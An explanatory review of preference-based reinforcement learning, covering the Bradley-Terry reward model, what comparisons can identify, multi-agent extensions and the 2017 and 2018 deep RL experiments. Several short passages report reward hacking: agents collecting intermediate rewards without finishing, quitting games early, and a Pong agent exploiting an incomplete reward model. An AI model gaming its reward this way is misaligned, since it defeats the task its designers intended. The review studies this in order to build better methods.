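# Preference-based reinforcement learning, from one agent to several

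## Learning from comparisons: the setting and its basic ideas

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward that a designer has written in advance. A teacher watches two short recordings and picks one, and over many such choices the learning algorithm steers the agent towards the kind of behaviour the teacher prefers. The teacher may be a person, a language model or, very often in experiments, a script that chooses according to a hidden reward (a simulated teacher).

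According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The more familiar name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came later. Many authors use the two names interchangeably, but Kaufmann and colleagues treat the newer one as broader because it also covers corrections, numerical ratings and advice in ordinary language.

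### Agents, rewards and trajectories

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm that has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, past a laptop and a person. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the person. The *action* is the arm's next movement. After each action the environment moves to a new state, possibly partly by chance. In the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, the new state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state either one action or a probability for every possible action.

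One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the second or so in which the cup passes the laptop. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also estimate the *value* of a state, which is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, and the *Q-value* of a state and an action, which is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy.

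All of this presupposes a reward, which can be hard to specify. A designer could reward the arm for progress towards the far side of the desk, but the arm may then take the shortest line, directly over the laptop. So the designer subtracts something for closeness to the laptop, closeness to the person and tilting the cup, and must weight each term against the others. People who would recognise a good delivery at once usually cannot say how long a detour is worth one degree less of tilt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the same difficulty for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

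Rewarding only the finished delivery removes the need for weights, but then the agent has almost nothing to learn from until it happens to succeed. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for events that tend to accompany success. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. This is usually called reward hacking, where the behaviour scores highly on the reward as written but fails at the task the designer intended.

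### Why compare, and not score or demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues argue that it isn't practical for a person to supply the robot's reward by hand at every step, because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead ask for a modest number of judgements and use them to fit a *reward model*, a function that assigns a reward to every state and action. The agent then trains on the rewards from this model.

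The judgements could take the form of demonstrations, but a person cannot easily demonstrate the right motion for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one, and an agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to do better than its demonstrator. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want the machine to do. Merker and colleagues motivate their work with lapses of attention. Somebody guiding the arm may keep the coffee clear of the laptop but forget about the person, and asking for another demonstration means relying on somebody who has already struggled to give one.

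Choosing between two recordings requires no skill at the task, but evidence that people find it easier than giving demonstrations is limited. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) includes a user study of a system that added comparisons to demonstrations. Users thought the system produced a better robot and preferred it for training, but they did not rate it easier to use than demonstrations alone (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait of about 45 seconds while the system generated each pair. Because users still had to give demonstrations, the study is weak evidence about comparisons on their own, though it suggests that waiting can offset the effort saved by asking a simple question.

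The case against numerical scores has better support. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on a crowdwork platform, with 100 people on each, and randomly assigned each person to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. The tasks included estimating people's ages from photographs, estimating distances between cities and rating advertising taglines. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings to measure both groups by the same standard. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven tasks (for the two without a correct answer, "error" meant disagreement between people). For city distances, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. For taglines, the error rates were much closer, at 29% and 31%. Some of the time saved probably comes from needing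 fewer answers, since each comparison covers two items. The drop in errors is harder to explain that way, and Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one and then ranking the scores.

However, none of those tasks involved watching an agent behave, and there is evidence on the other side. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had people rate single trajectories in classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good", and report that the raters found this less demanding and less frustrating than comparing pairs. They also note that a comparison carries one bit of information, does not express how much better the winner is, and gives a teacher who sees two terrible deliveries no way to object to both. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says only that researchers *assume* comparisons to be easier than absolute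 scores, and this caution seems right. Comparisons are cheap to collect and need no common scale, but whether they are the least tiring question probably depends on the task and on how alike the two recordings are.

### From choices to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

To get numbers out of choices one needs an assumption about how the teacher chooses. Almost everyone uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a score and makes the probability of preferring one item to another depend only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues take the score of a segment $\sigma$ to be the sum of its predicted rewards, $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$, which gives

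$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

They compare this with the Elo ratings of chess, which estimate who will win from the difference between two players' points. The formula was still standard eight years later, when *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) stated it in the same form.

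Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that the choices which the teacher actually made come out as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\hat r)=-\sum \left[\mu_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The label $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the teacher chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ if the second, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie.

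Suppose the reward model assigns the three steps of one clip the rewards (1, 0, 1) and the three steps of another (0, 1, 0). The sums are 2 and 1, so the difference is 1, and the model predicts that the teacher will prefer the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$. The loss is $-\ln 0.731=0.313$ if the teacher agrees and $-\ln 0.269=1.313$ if the teacher picks the other clip. Training increases the difference between the sums after agreement and decreases it after disagreement. The slope of the loss with respect to this difference has magnitude 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so an unexpected answer produces a gradient nearly three times as large as an expected one.

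The formula in this example uses only the sum of each clip's rewards, so rewards of (2, 0, 0) for the first clip would fit the comparison as well as (1, 0, 1). Working out which step led the teacher to prefer a clip is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it takes many overlapping comparisons.

The formula also rests on assumptions about people. Merker and colleagues note that it normally leaves out attention, which amounts to assuming that the teacher weighs everything that matters in every segment. It also assumes that the teacher judges a segment only by the reward collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and propose scoring a segment by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

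### What comparisons can and cannot identify

If we add 5 to the reward of every step in the example, the sums become 17 and 16, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.731. The same holds for any constant, as long as the two clips have the same length. So comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function plus a constant, no matter how many we collect.

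If every episode lasts equally long, the shift is harmless, because it adds the same amount to every return. In tasks that end on success, it can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, so its best policy is to hurry. Adding 2 to the reward at each step makes the agent gain 1 point per step, so its best policy is never to arrive. Both reward functions fit the teacher's choices equally well. Knox and colleagues report very poor results from this problem in their own grid-world experiments, and suspect it partly explains why so many researchers make all episodes the same length.

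Multiplying the rewards, by contrast, changes the probability. If all the rewards double, the sums become 4 and 2, their difference becomes 2, and the probability rises to 0.881. The best policy stays the same because doubling every return preserves their order, but the model now predicts that the teacher will pick the weaker clip about 12 times in 100 instead of 27. Within the model, larger rewards are equivalent to a more consistent teacher, so the learned scale has no meaning apart from the teacher's error rate.

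The teacher's errors are useful because their frequency indicates how much better one clip is than the other. For example, a teacher might choose the better clip 95% of the time when it is much better, but only 60% of the time when it is slightly better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited comparisons between segments of every kind determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided the teacher errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula prescribes at a known noise level. The data even rule out an unknown constant added to every reward, but only because the theorem allows comparisons between segments of different lengths, including empty ones. If the teacher compares only whole trajectories from the start, the data don't fully determine the reward, since adding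 a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving changes neither the comparisons nor the best policies.

A teacher who never errs reveals only the order of outcomes, which may not be enough to identify the best action. Knox and colleagues construct a choice between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble that yields either $w$ or −10 with equal probability. For any positive $w$, a perfect teacher ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. The rankings are therefore the same for $w=11$ and $w=9$, but the gamble is worth taking only when $w=11$. Real teachers fall somewhere between the two idealisations. Their mistakes are unlikely to follow the logistic curve closely, so it seems safer to rely on the order of learned rewards than on their exact proportions.

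### Online and offline learning

In *online* learning, the teacher compares new pairs of recordings as the agent trains. The teacher's answers update the reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the recordings that the teacher sees next. Christiano and colleagues found that this loop helps to prevent the agent from exploiting errors in the reward model, since a policy that drifts towards a false source of reward soon appears in the recordings. However, the reward that the agent is trained to maximise keeps changing.

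*Offline* learning starts from a fixed set of recordings and answers, and no further questions are possible. Its success therefore depends on the dataset's coverage, meaning how well the data represent the behaviour of the policies of interest.

### Several agents

Now a second robot is on the desk, coming the other way, and the gap between the laptop and the wall is wide enough for only one arm. Each robot can go or wait. In the table, the first number is robot A's reward and the second is robot B's.

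| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −3, −3 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Robot A now has no single best action, because going is right only if B waits. The situation in the table is a simple example of a *Markov game*, with only one step. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define a Markov game as a sequence of steps at which all the agents observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The combined action determines the next state, and each agent collects its own reward. The agents' policies together form the *joint policy*.

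In a team with a *shared reward*, in any given cell, both robots would receive the same number, for instance the sum of the two entries. They would then have no conflict over who goes first, but they would still need to coordinate, because they will collide if each counts on the other to wait. With *individual rewards*, as in the table, A and B would each like to go first.

An agent's *best response* is the policy that earns it the most while everyone else's policy stays fixed. A joint policy in which every agent is already playing a best response is a *Nash equilibrium*, because no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. "A goes, B waits" is one: A would fall from 2 to 0 by switching, and B from 1 to −3. "A waits, B goes" is another. To measure how far some other joint policy $\pi$ is from equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues add up what each agent could gain by a change of its own,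 and call the total the *Nash gap*:

$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\pi)=\sum_i\left[\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\right].$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. If both robots wait, each could gain 2 by going, so the gap is 4. If both go, each could gain 4 by waiting, so the gap is 8. The gap is zero at either equilibrium.

A gap of zero does not mean that the outcome is good. In a third equilibrium, each robot goes with probability 1/3 and expects a reward of 1/3, which is less than the worse-off robot receives in either of the other two equilibria.

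Zhang and colleagues adapt comparisons to this setting with one change, giving each pair of recordings a separate label for each agent. Each label follows the Bradley-Terry formula for that agent's own summed reward. If the teacher compares "A goes, B waits" with "A waits, B goes", the label for A favours the first recording with probability 0.731, and the label for B favours the second with the same probability. A single label for the better recording would not capture this disagreement.

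The unknown scale matters more with several agents than with one. Doubling A's rewards does not change the equilibria, but it changes the size of the Nash gap. Adding A's learned reward to B's to get a team total also requires a common scale, which separate sets of labels provide only if the teachers who gave them are equally consistent.

The word "multi-agent" has two senses in this literature. In the first, several agents act in one environment and affect one another, like the robots at the gap. In the second, a single learner trains by playing against itself. Two versions of its policy each produce some behaviour, a teacher chooses between the results, and each version's score is its probability of winning that comparison. The two versions need not act in a shared environment; a language model can simply write two answers to one question. Kaufmann and colleagues list work of this kind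 under Nash learning from human feedback. It uses the same definition of equilibrium, but the equilibrium there is a single policy that no rival beats more than half the time, whereas at the gap it is an arrangement between two robots.

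## From ranked policies to the deep algorithm of 2017

### Small tasks, 2011 to 2016

The two groups that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 ranked different things. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked actions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. In a given state, their algorithm tries each action, lets the current policy finish the episode and compares the outcomes. It learns from many such comparisons to rank the actions in any state, and the new policy takes the top-ranked action. The designer doesn't have to put a number on an outcome such as a patient's death, but the method requires a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly.

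In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an expert rank whole runs. They were thinking of robot swarms, where an engineer may recognize good behavior in the swarm but be unable to say what reward each robot should get. One of their two test problems had two interacting robots, so the question of several agents was present from the start. In each round, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether the run beats the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences before the next demonstration.

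A year later, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tried to ask the expert fewer questions. They describe a run by a vector $u$ of the fractions of time the robot spent in different kinds of situation, and give the run the utility $\langle w,u\rangle$, a weighted sum. After a few rankings, many weight vectors $w$ still fit the answers, so for each candidate the algorithm estimates the average, over those vectors, of the candidate's utility or the current best run's, whichever is higher. It then demonstrates the candidate with the highest average. A candidate that might be excellent can therefore be chosen over one that is safe but mediocre. They tested the algorithm on a simulated cancer treatment and on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. With about 15 rankings from a scripted expert, it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which infers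 a reward from an expert's demonstration.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, inferred the policy directly, without a utility. They assumed that the teacher had a target policy in mind and tended to prefer whichever of two short clips looked more like that policy. The algorithm kept a probability distribution over policies and revised it after every answer. The teacher was again a script. In mountain car, 50 queries chosen for their expected effect on this distribution worked as well as 500 random ones, but on a bicycle-balancing task the choice of queries made little difference.

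*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes. In a simulated grid world, the user made more mistakes when the algorithm underestimated the user's competence. An algorithm that gives the user's answers too little weight learns more slowly, so it keeps showing poor runs that are hard to tell apart.

These methods were all small in scale. The policies of Wilson and colleagues had between 12 and 100 parameters and relied on hand-built features, such as powers of the car's position and speed. *APRIL* obtained its features by clustering sensor readings, so nobody had to design them by hand, but it recorded only the fraction of time spent in each cluster, which discards the order of events. Asking about whole runs was also an inefficient use of an expert, since a bicycle run in the 2014 experiments could last 30,000 steps and yielded a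 single yes or no.

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues took the loop of demonstration, comparison and update from Akrour's group and the short clips from Wilson and colleagues. Their policy and reward model were both deep neural networks, so the reward no longer had to be a weighted sum of features chosen beforehand. They applied the method to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games played from the screen image. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments had, but because the clips were short, this took less than ten times as much human time.

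Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. A selection step picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

Recordings go from the policy to the person, comparisons from the person to the reward model, and updated reward parameters back to the policy, with no process waiting for another. Some earlier systems learned only during episodes in which a trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues consider that infeasible for Atari, because learning the games takes far more play than anyone could supervise.

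Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because the predicted reward keeps changing, and these methods had already worked with changing rewards elsewhere. They adjust the policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises expected return. The team used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots, mostly with the settings that work for ordinary rewards. They tuned only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping actions varied, because an agent that has settled into a routine may no longer try the behaviour that the revised reward favours.

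Clips last about 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, on Atari. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". In 5,500 Atari comparisons, people see at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million training steps, or about half of one per cent.

Wilson and colleagues started both clips of a pair from the same state, which requires resetting the environment at will. Christiano and colleagues did not assume this was possible, so their clips generally begin in different situations. For example, one Atari agent may have three lives left and the other only one. Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors written instructions to ignore such differences and judge only what happens in the clip. Contractors were to treat an agent that is already dead when the clip starts as average play, and an agent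 that dies during the clip as bad. These rules fit the assumption that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards inside it, so the experiments are poor evidence that people judge clips this way without instructions.

### Fitting a reward to fallible answers

The reward model minimises the cross-entropy loss of the Bradley-Terry model, with some changes that proved useful in early trials. One change concerns mistakes. In the plain model, a teacher's error rate falls towards zero as the difference between two clips grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong key or look away, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to

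$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.1\times\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For the pair of clips with summed rewards of 2 and 1, the prediction drops only slightly, from 0.731 to $0.9\times 0.731+0.05=0.708$. The change is larger for confident predictions because $P'$ always stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points higher and the teacher picks the other. Under the plain formula, the loss is 10 and its slope with respect to the difference is almost 1, so a single accidental choice can strongly affect the reward model. Under the adjusted formula, the loss is about 3 and the slope is below 0.001, so the answer is in effect ignored as a mistake. For the pair that is only 1 point apart, a surprising answer still has a slope of 0.61, compared with 0.73 before, so the reward model continues to learn from close comparisons.

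The 2017 algorithm also trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set. It normalises each model's output separately, then averages the three to get the predicted reward. Without normalisation, a model that happened to produce large numbers would dominate the average, since comparisons do little to determine the scale of the reward.

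A neural network trained on a few hundred labels can easily overfit. Each reward model therefore has a held-out validation set containing a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the data. The system adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the penalty is too strong and the network is learning less than it could, while a much higher ratio would suggest that it is memorising individual answers. On some tasks, including Atari, training also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

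Before the reward reaches the agent, the system shifts it to a mean of zero and scales it to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Comparisons don't determine what constant is added to the reward, so the shift sets it. Setting it this way is safe only when episodes have a fixed length, and Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes. On the robot tasks, falling over incurs a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the agent has to learn about that penalty from comparisons. On Atari, the agent receives no signal when it loses a life or when the game restarts.

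"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) removed the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell, because such an ending tells the agent something about the task and the comparisons were meant to be the only source of guidance. For the same reason, the researchers blanked out the score on the Atari screen, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

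### Which pairs to ask about, and when

To choose its questions, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. Each of the three reward models predicts the winner of each pair, and the system shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. For example, the three might give the left clip probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 in one pair and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 in another. The person sees the first pair, because at least one of the models must be badly wrong about it. In the second pair, all three probabilities are close to 0.5, so there is little disagreement for an answer to resolve, and it would probably be less informative.

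Christiano and colleagues call choosing questions by disagreement among reward predictors a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, as *APRIL* did with its linear utility, but left that to future work. Disagreement shows where the reward is uncertain, but that uncertainty may be about behaviour that no sensible policy would produce.

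The timing of the questions is also a trade-off, because the agent needs a usable reward at the start, but questions asked then can only be about clumsy behaviour. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons (175 out of 700) come from a randomly initialised policy. After that, the rate of questions is proportional to $2\times10^6/(T+2\times10^6)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far, so it falls to half after 2 million frames and a quarter after 6 million. Atari runs begin with 500 comparisons of random play, and the reward model trains on these for 200 passes before the agent starts learning. Otherwise the agent might learn a bad policy from an untrained reward and never recover. The rate then falls more slowly than on the robot tasks, to about one eleventh of its initial level at 50 million frames.

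On Atari the reward model also trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels do not outweigh those about new behaviour. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the model no longer trains on the first 2,500.

### Eight simulated robots

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used to measure the result. Eight of these were robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing one pendulum or two, reaching for a target with an arm, swimming, and moving on one, two or four legs or as a flat "half-cheetah". For each task, they trained one agent on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Another agent trained directly on the true reward. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most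 of the human answers, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer, but one of the researchers labelled the clips for the arm and the half-cheetah.

With 700 labels the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels they did slightly better on average than agents that received the true reward, even though the labels contained no information beyond that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from, because a reward model fitted to whole clips tends to give credit to everything that usually comes before a success and so rewards the agent earlier. If they are right, the ambiguity about which step deserves the credit, usually a weakness of comparisons, helped slightly here.

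Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, however, human labels did considerably better. The contractors' instructions ranked standing upright above speed, which turned out to help a robot that had not yet learned to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

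The comparison between human and simulated feedback is less certain than the curves suggest, because each human-feedback curve shows a single run, whereas the simulated ones are averages of five. Training on a learned reward varied more from run to run than ordinary training, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, progress was irregular because one contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule.

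The contractors were also mostly following instructions rather than expressing their own preferences. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right or, if both moved about equally far, the one whose centre was higher. For the arm, they were told to rate being near the target for a while and then far from it as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Christiano and colleagues had also removed the penalty for large torques from the true rewards, because a viewer cannot see torque. These choices are sensible in a first test, but the result shows that non-experts can apply somebody else's short verbal rule consistently enough to train a robot, which is easier than conveying a goal that nobody has written down.

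### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder. Each of the seven games had one run with 5,500 human comparisons, while the curves for simulated labels are averages of three runs. The paper again gives the simulated label counts as 350, 700 and 1,400, probably by mistake, since the same paragraph discusses results with 3,300. The contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips make little sense to someone who does not know the rules.

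With the simulated teacher, 3,300 labels were enough to match or approach ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert the agents came close to that level but took longer. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never reached it, but they did learn to play, often clearing the first level of SpaceInvaders and scoring 20 points at Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and were often comparable to a simulated set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues offer several explanations. Contractors make mistakes, those working on the same run may judge differently, and they label at an uneven rate. If a contractor answers a thousand questions in one sitting, the labels all come from one stage of the agent's training and cover a narrow range of situations, whereas a script labels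 at an even pace. Better scheduling could fix the uneven coverage, and perhaps the inconsistency, even if the contractors' judgment did not improve.

In Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level. With simulated labels, it eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The human labels probably failed because a clip of under two seconds from Qbert is confusing to watch, whereas the script that generated the simulated labels only had to read off the reward. A simulated teacher can therefore hide the difficulty that matters with human teachers, and many later experiments use only simulated ones.

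In Enduro, the contractors' labels worked better than the simulated teacher's. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely finds the reward. A3C, the ordinary algorithm used for comparison, fails for this reason. The simulated teacher fails too, because it is a script that reads the reward and declares a tie when neither clip contains any. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, even when no pass took place. With their labels the agent beat A3C and did about as well as DQN, another deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

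The gains on Ant and Enduro both came from people who departed from the true reward by favouring promising behaviour before the reward function did. These are the paper's most interesting results for anyone who hopes that human judgement can do more than approximate a score. However, each rests on one run and needs repeating, even though the explanation is plausible. The rate of agreement with the reward is also an imperfect measure of good teaching if a teacher who departs from the reward can produce a better agent than one who follows it perfectly.

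### A backflip in under an hour

For behaviours with no existing reward function, Christiano and colleagues had no score to compare, so they published videos of the trained agents. In the best-known example, Hopper learned from 900 comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. The half-cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to run forward on one leg. Each set of comparisons took less than an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars instead of overtaking them. It did so for a substantial part of each episode but had trouble when the background changed.

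These demonstrations come closest to the method's purpose, but they are the weakest evidence. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, knowing how the algorithm worked, and nobody measured how often the flips succeeded or repeated the training with someone else giving the feedback.

The cost estimate may have mattered as much as the videos. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly \$25, while collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost \$36 at the US minimum wage. Learning a separate reward model had cut the need for human interaction by a factor of about a thousand, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns. That holds when a contractor compares two clips of Pong, but would not if the teacher needed specialist training or several minutes per answer. Researchers went on to put a good deal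 of work into reducing the number of labels.

### Which parts of the algorithm mattered

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing one component of the algorithm at a time to see what each contributed. They used only simulated labels, so the results reflect the learning algorithm and not human error. Each robot task had 700 labels and five runs, and each game had about 5,500 labels and, in nearly all cases, three runs.

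Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the clips with single frames, only on the robot tasks, and performance fell considerably. The reward model would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same level. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the choice of length depended on the teacher's time. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun, to limit the time spent both getting oriented and watching extra frames. The right length presumably depends on the task, and the trouble with Qbert suggests that a single setting did not suit all seven games.

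In another ablation, the simulated teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing two clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though exact scores contain strictly more information. This is probably because the rewards vary greatly in size, which makes their exact values harder to predict than their order. On Atari, where the system had already clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, neither approach was consistently better across games.

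The human error with numbers that Shah and colleagues measured cannot explain this result, because the numbers here were error-free. Still, the result is a weaker argument for comparisons than it looks, because the obstacle was the varying scale of the rewards, and rescaling the targets might remove much of it.

Choosing questions by disagreement did not reliably help, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. This is probably because three networks give only a rough estimate of where the reward model is uncertain, and the pairs they disagree about are often unrepresentative of what the agent does. Confusing clips cannot explain the result, since the simulated teacher is never confused. The earlier results of Wilson and colleagues were also uneven, with a tenfold saving on one task and hardly any on another. The ablation without an ensemble does not settle the matter, because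 disagreement cannot be measured with a single reward model, so that version also chose its questions at random. Comparing it with the random-question version shows what averaging three models adds.

The most consequential ablation collected all the labels at the beginning of training. The reward model was therefore trained only on the behaviour of an untrained agent. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, where the predicted reward was little more than extrapolation. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them. The result was extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

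Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. It had probably learned that missing the ball is bad but not that scoring is good, because a beginner at Pong misses constantly and rarely gets the ball past the opponent, so early clips show many lost points and few won ones. The agent then maximized the reward it was given, and nobody could have told from the predicted reward alone that anything was wrong. A person who saw one of those rallies next to a winning shot would have corrected the model.

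Christiano and colleagues conclude that people generally have to give feedback throughout learning rather than all of it beforehand. This conclusion is broader than their experiment supports. The early labels failed because they covered only the behaviour of an agent that had learned nothing, and a fixed set of labels that also covered good play might have done much better. In Pong, the opponent is a fixed program, so the situations changed only because the agent itself improved. When several agents learn together, each also meets new situations because the others have changed, so labels can go out of date even for an agent whose own policy has stayed the same.

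### From robots to language models

Developers later used the same procedure to train language models, with a person comparing two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the newer name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to publications from 2021 and 2022. In the July 2025 version of their survey, they write that the approach played a decisive role in directing language models towards what people want, though they still find many of its fundamental techniques in control and robotics. Developers in 2026 have two main ways of using comparisons: they can fit a reward model and optimise it, as in 2017, or adjust the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Hardly anyone used the direct method for many years, and interest in it revived largely because of language model fine-tuning.

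## Getting more from each label, 2018 to 2026

Christiano and colleagues expected diminishing returns from reducing the number of labels further, but researchers kept trying to reduce it, partly because each set of comparisons teaches only one behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems. A person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information per hour, and an agent that begins by acting at random produces clips so similar that comparing them conveys very little.

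### Demonstrations before comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues began with demonstrations from an expert game tester, who played three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first imitates these recordings using deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which estimates a Q-value for every action and pushes the value of the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin. Then the agent plays, an annotator compares clips of its play, and the reward model trains on the answers. The loop continues much as in 2017, except that the demonstrations stay in the agent's memory. In some runs the researchers also created labels without the annotator by pairing the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as preferred. This increased the number of initial labels from 500 to 1,500.

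With a simulated teacher, demonstrations and comparisons together beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. In Qbert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but in Enduro, where the tester played worse than the trained agents, they lowered the score.

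One of these results changes the picture from 2017, when simulated labels failed in Enduro and human labels succeeded. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the policy-gradient learner A3C with DQN, and simulated labels alone then gave a score of about 1,600, compared with 0 before. The contractors' advantage in 2017 may therefore have compensated for a learner that explored badly. (In BeamRider the change of learner had the opposite effect, and the score fell from 10,000 to 3,000.)

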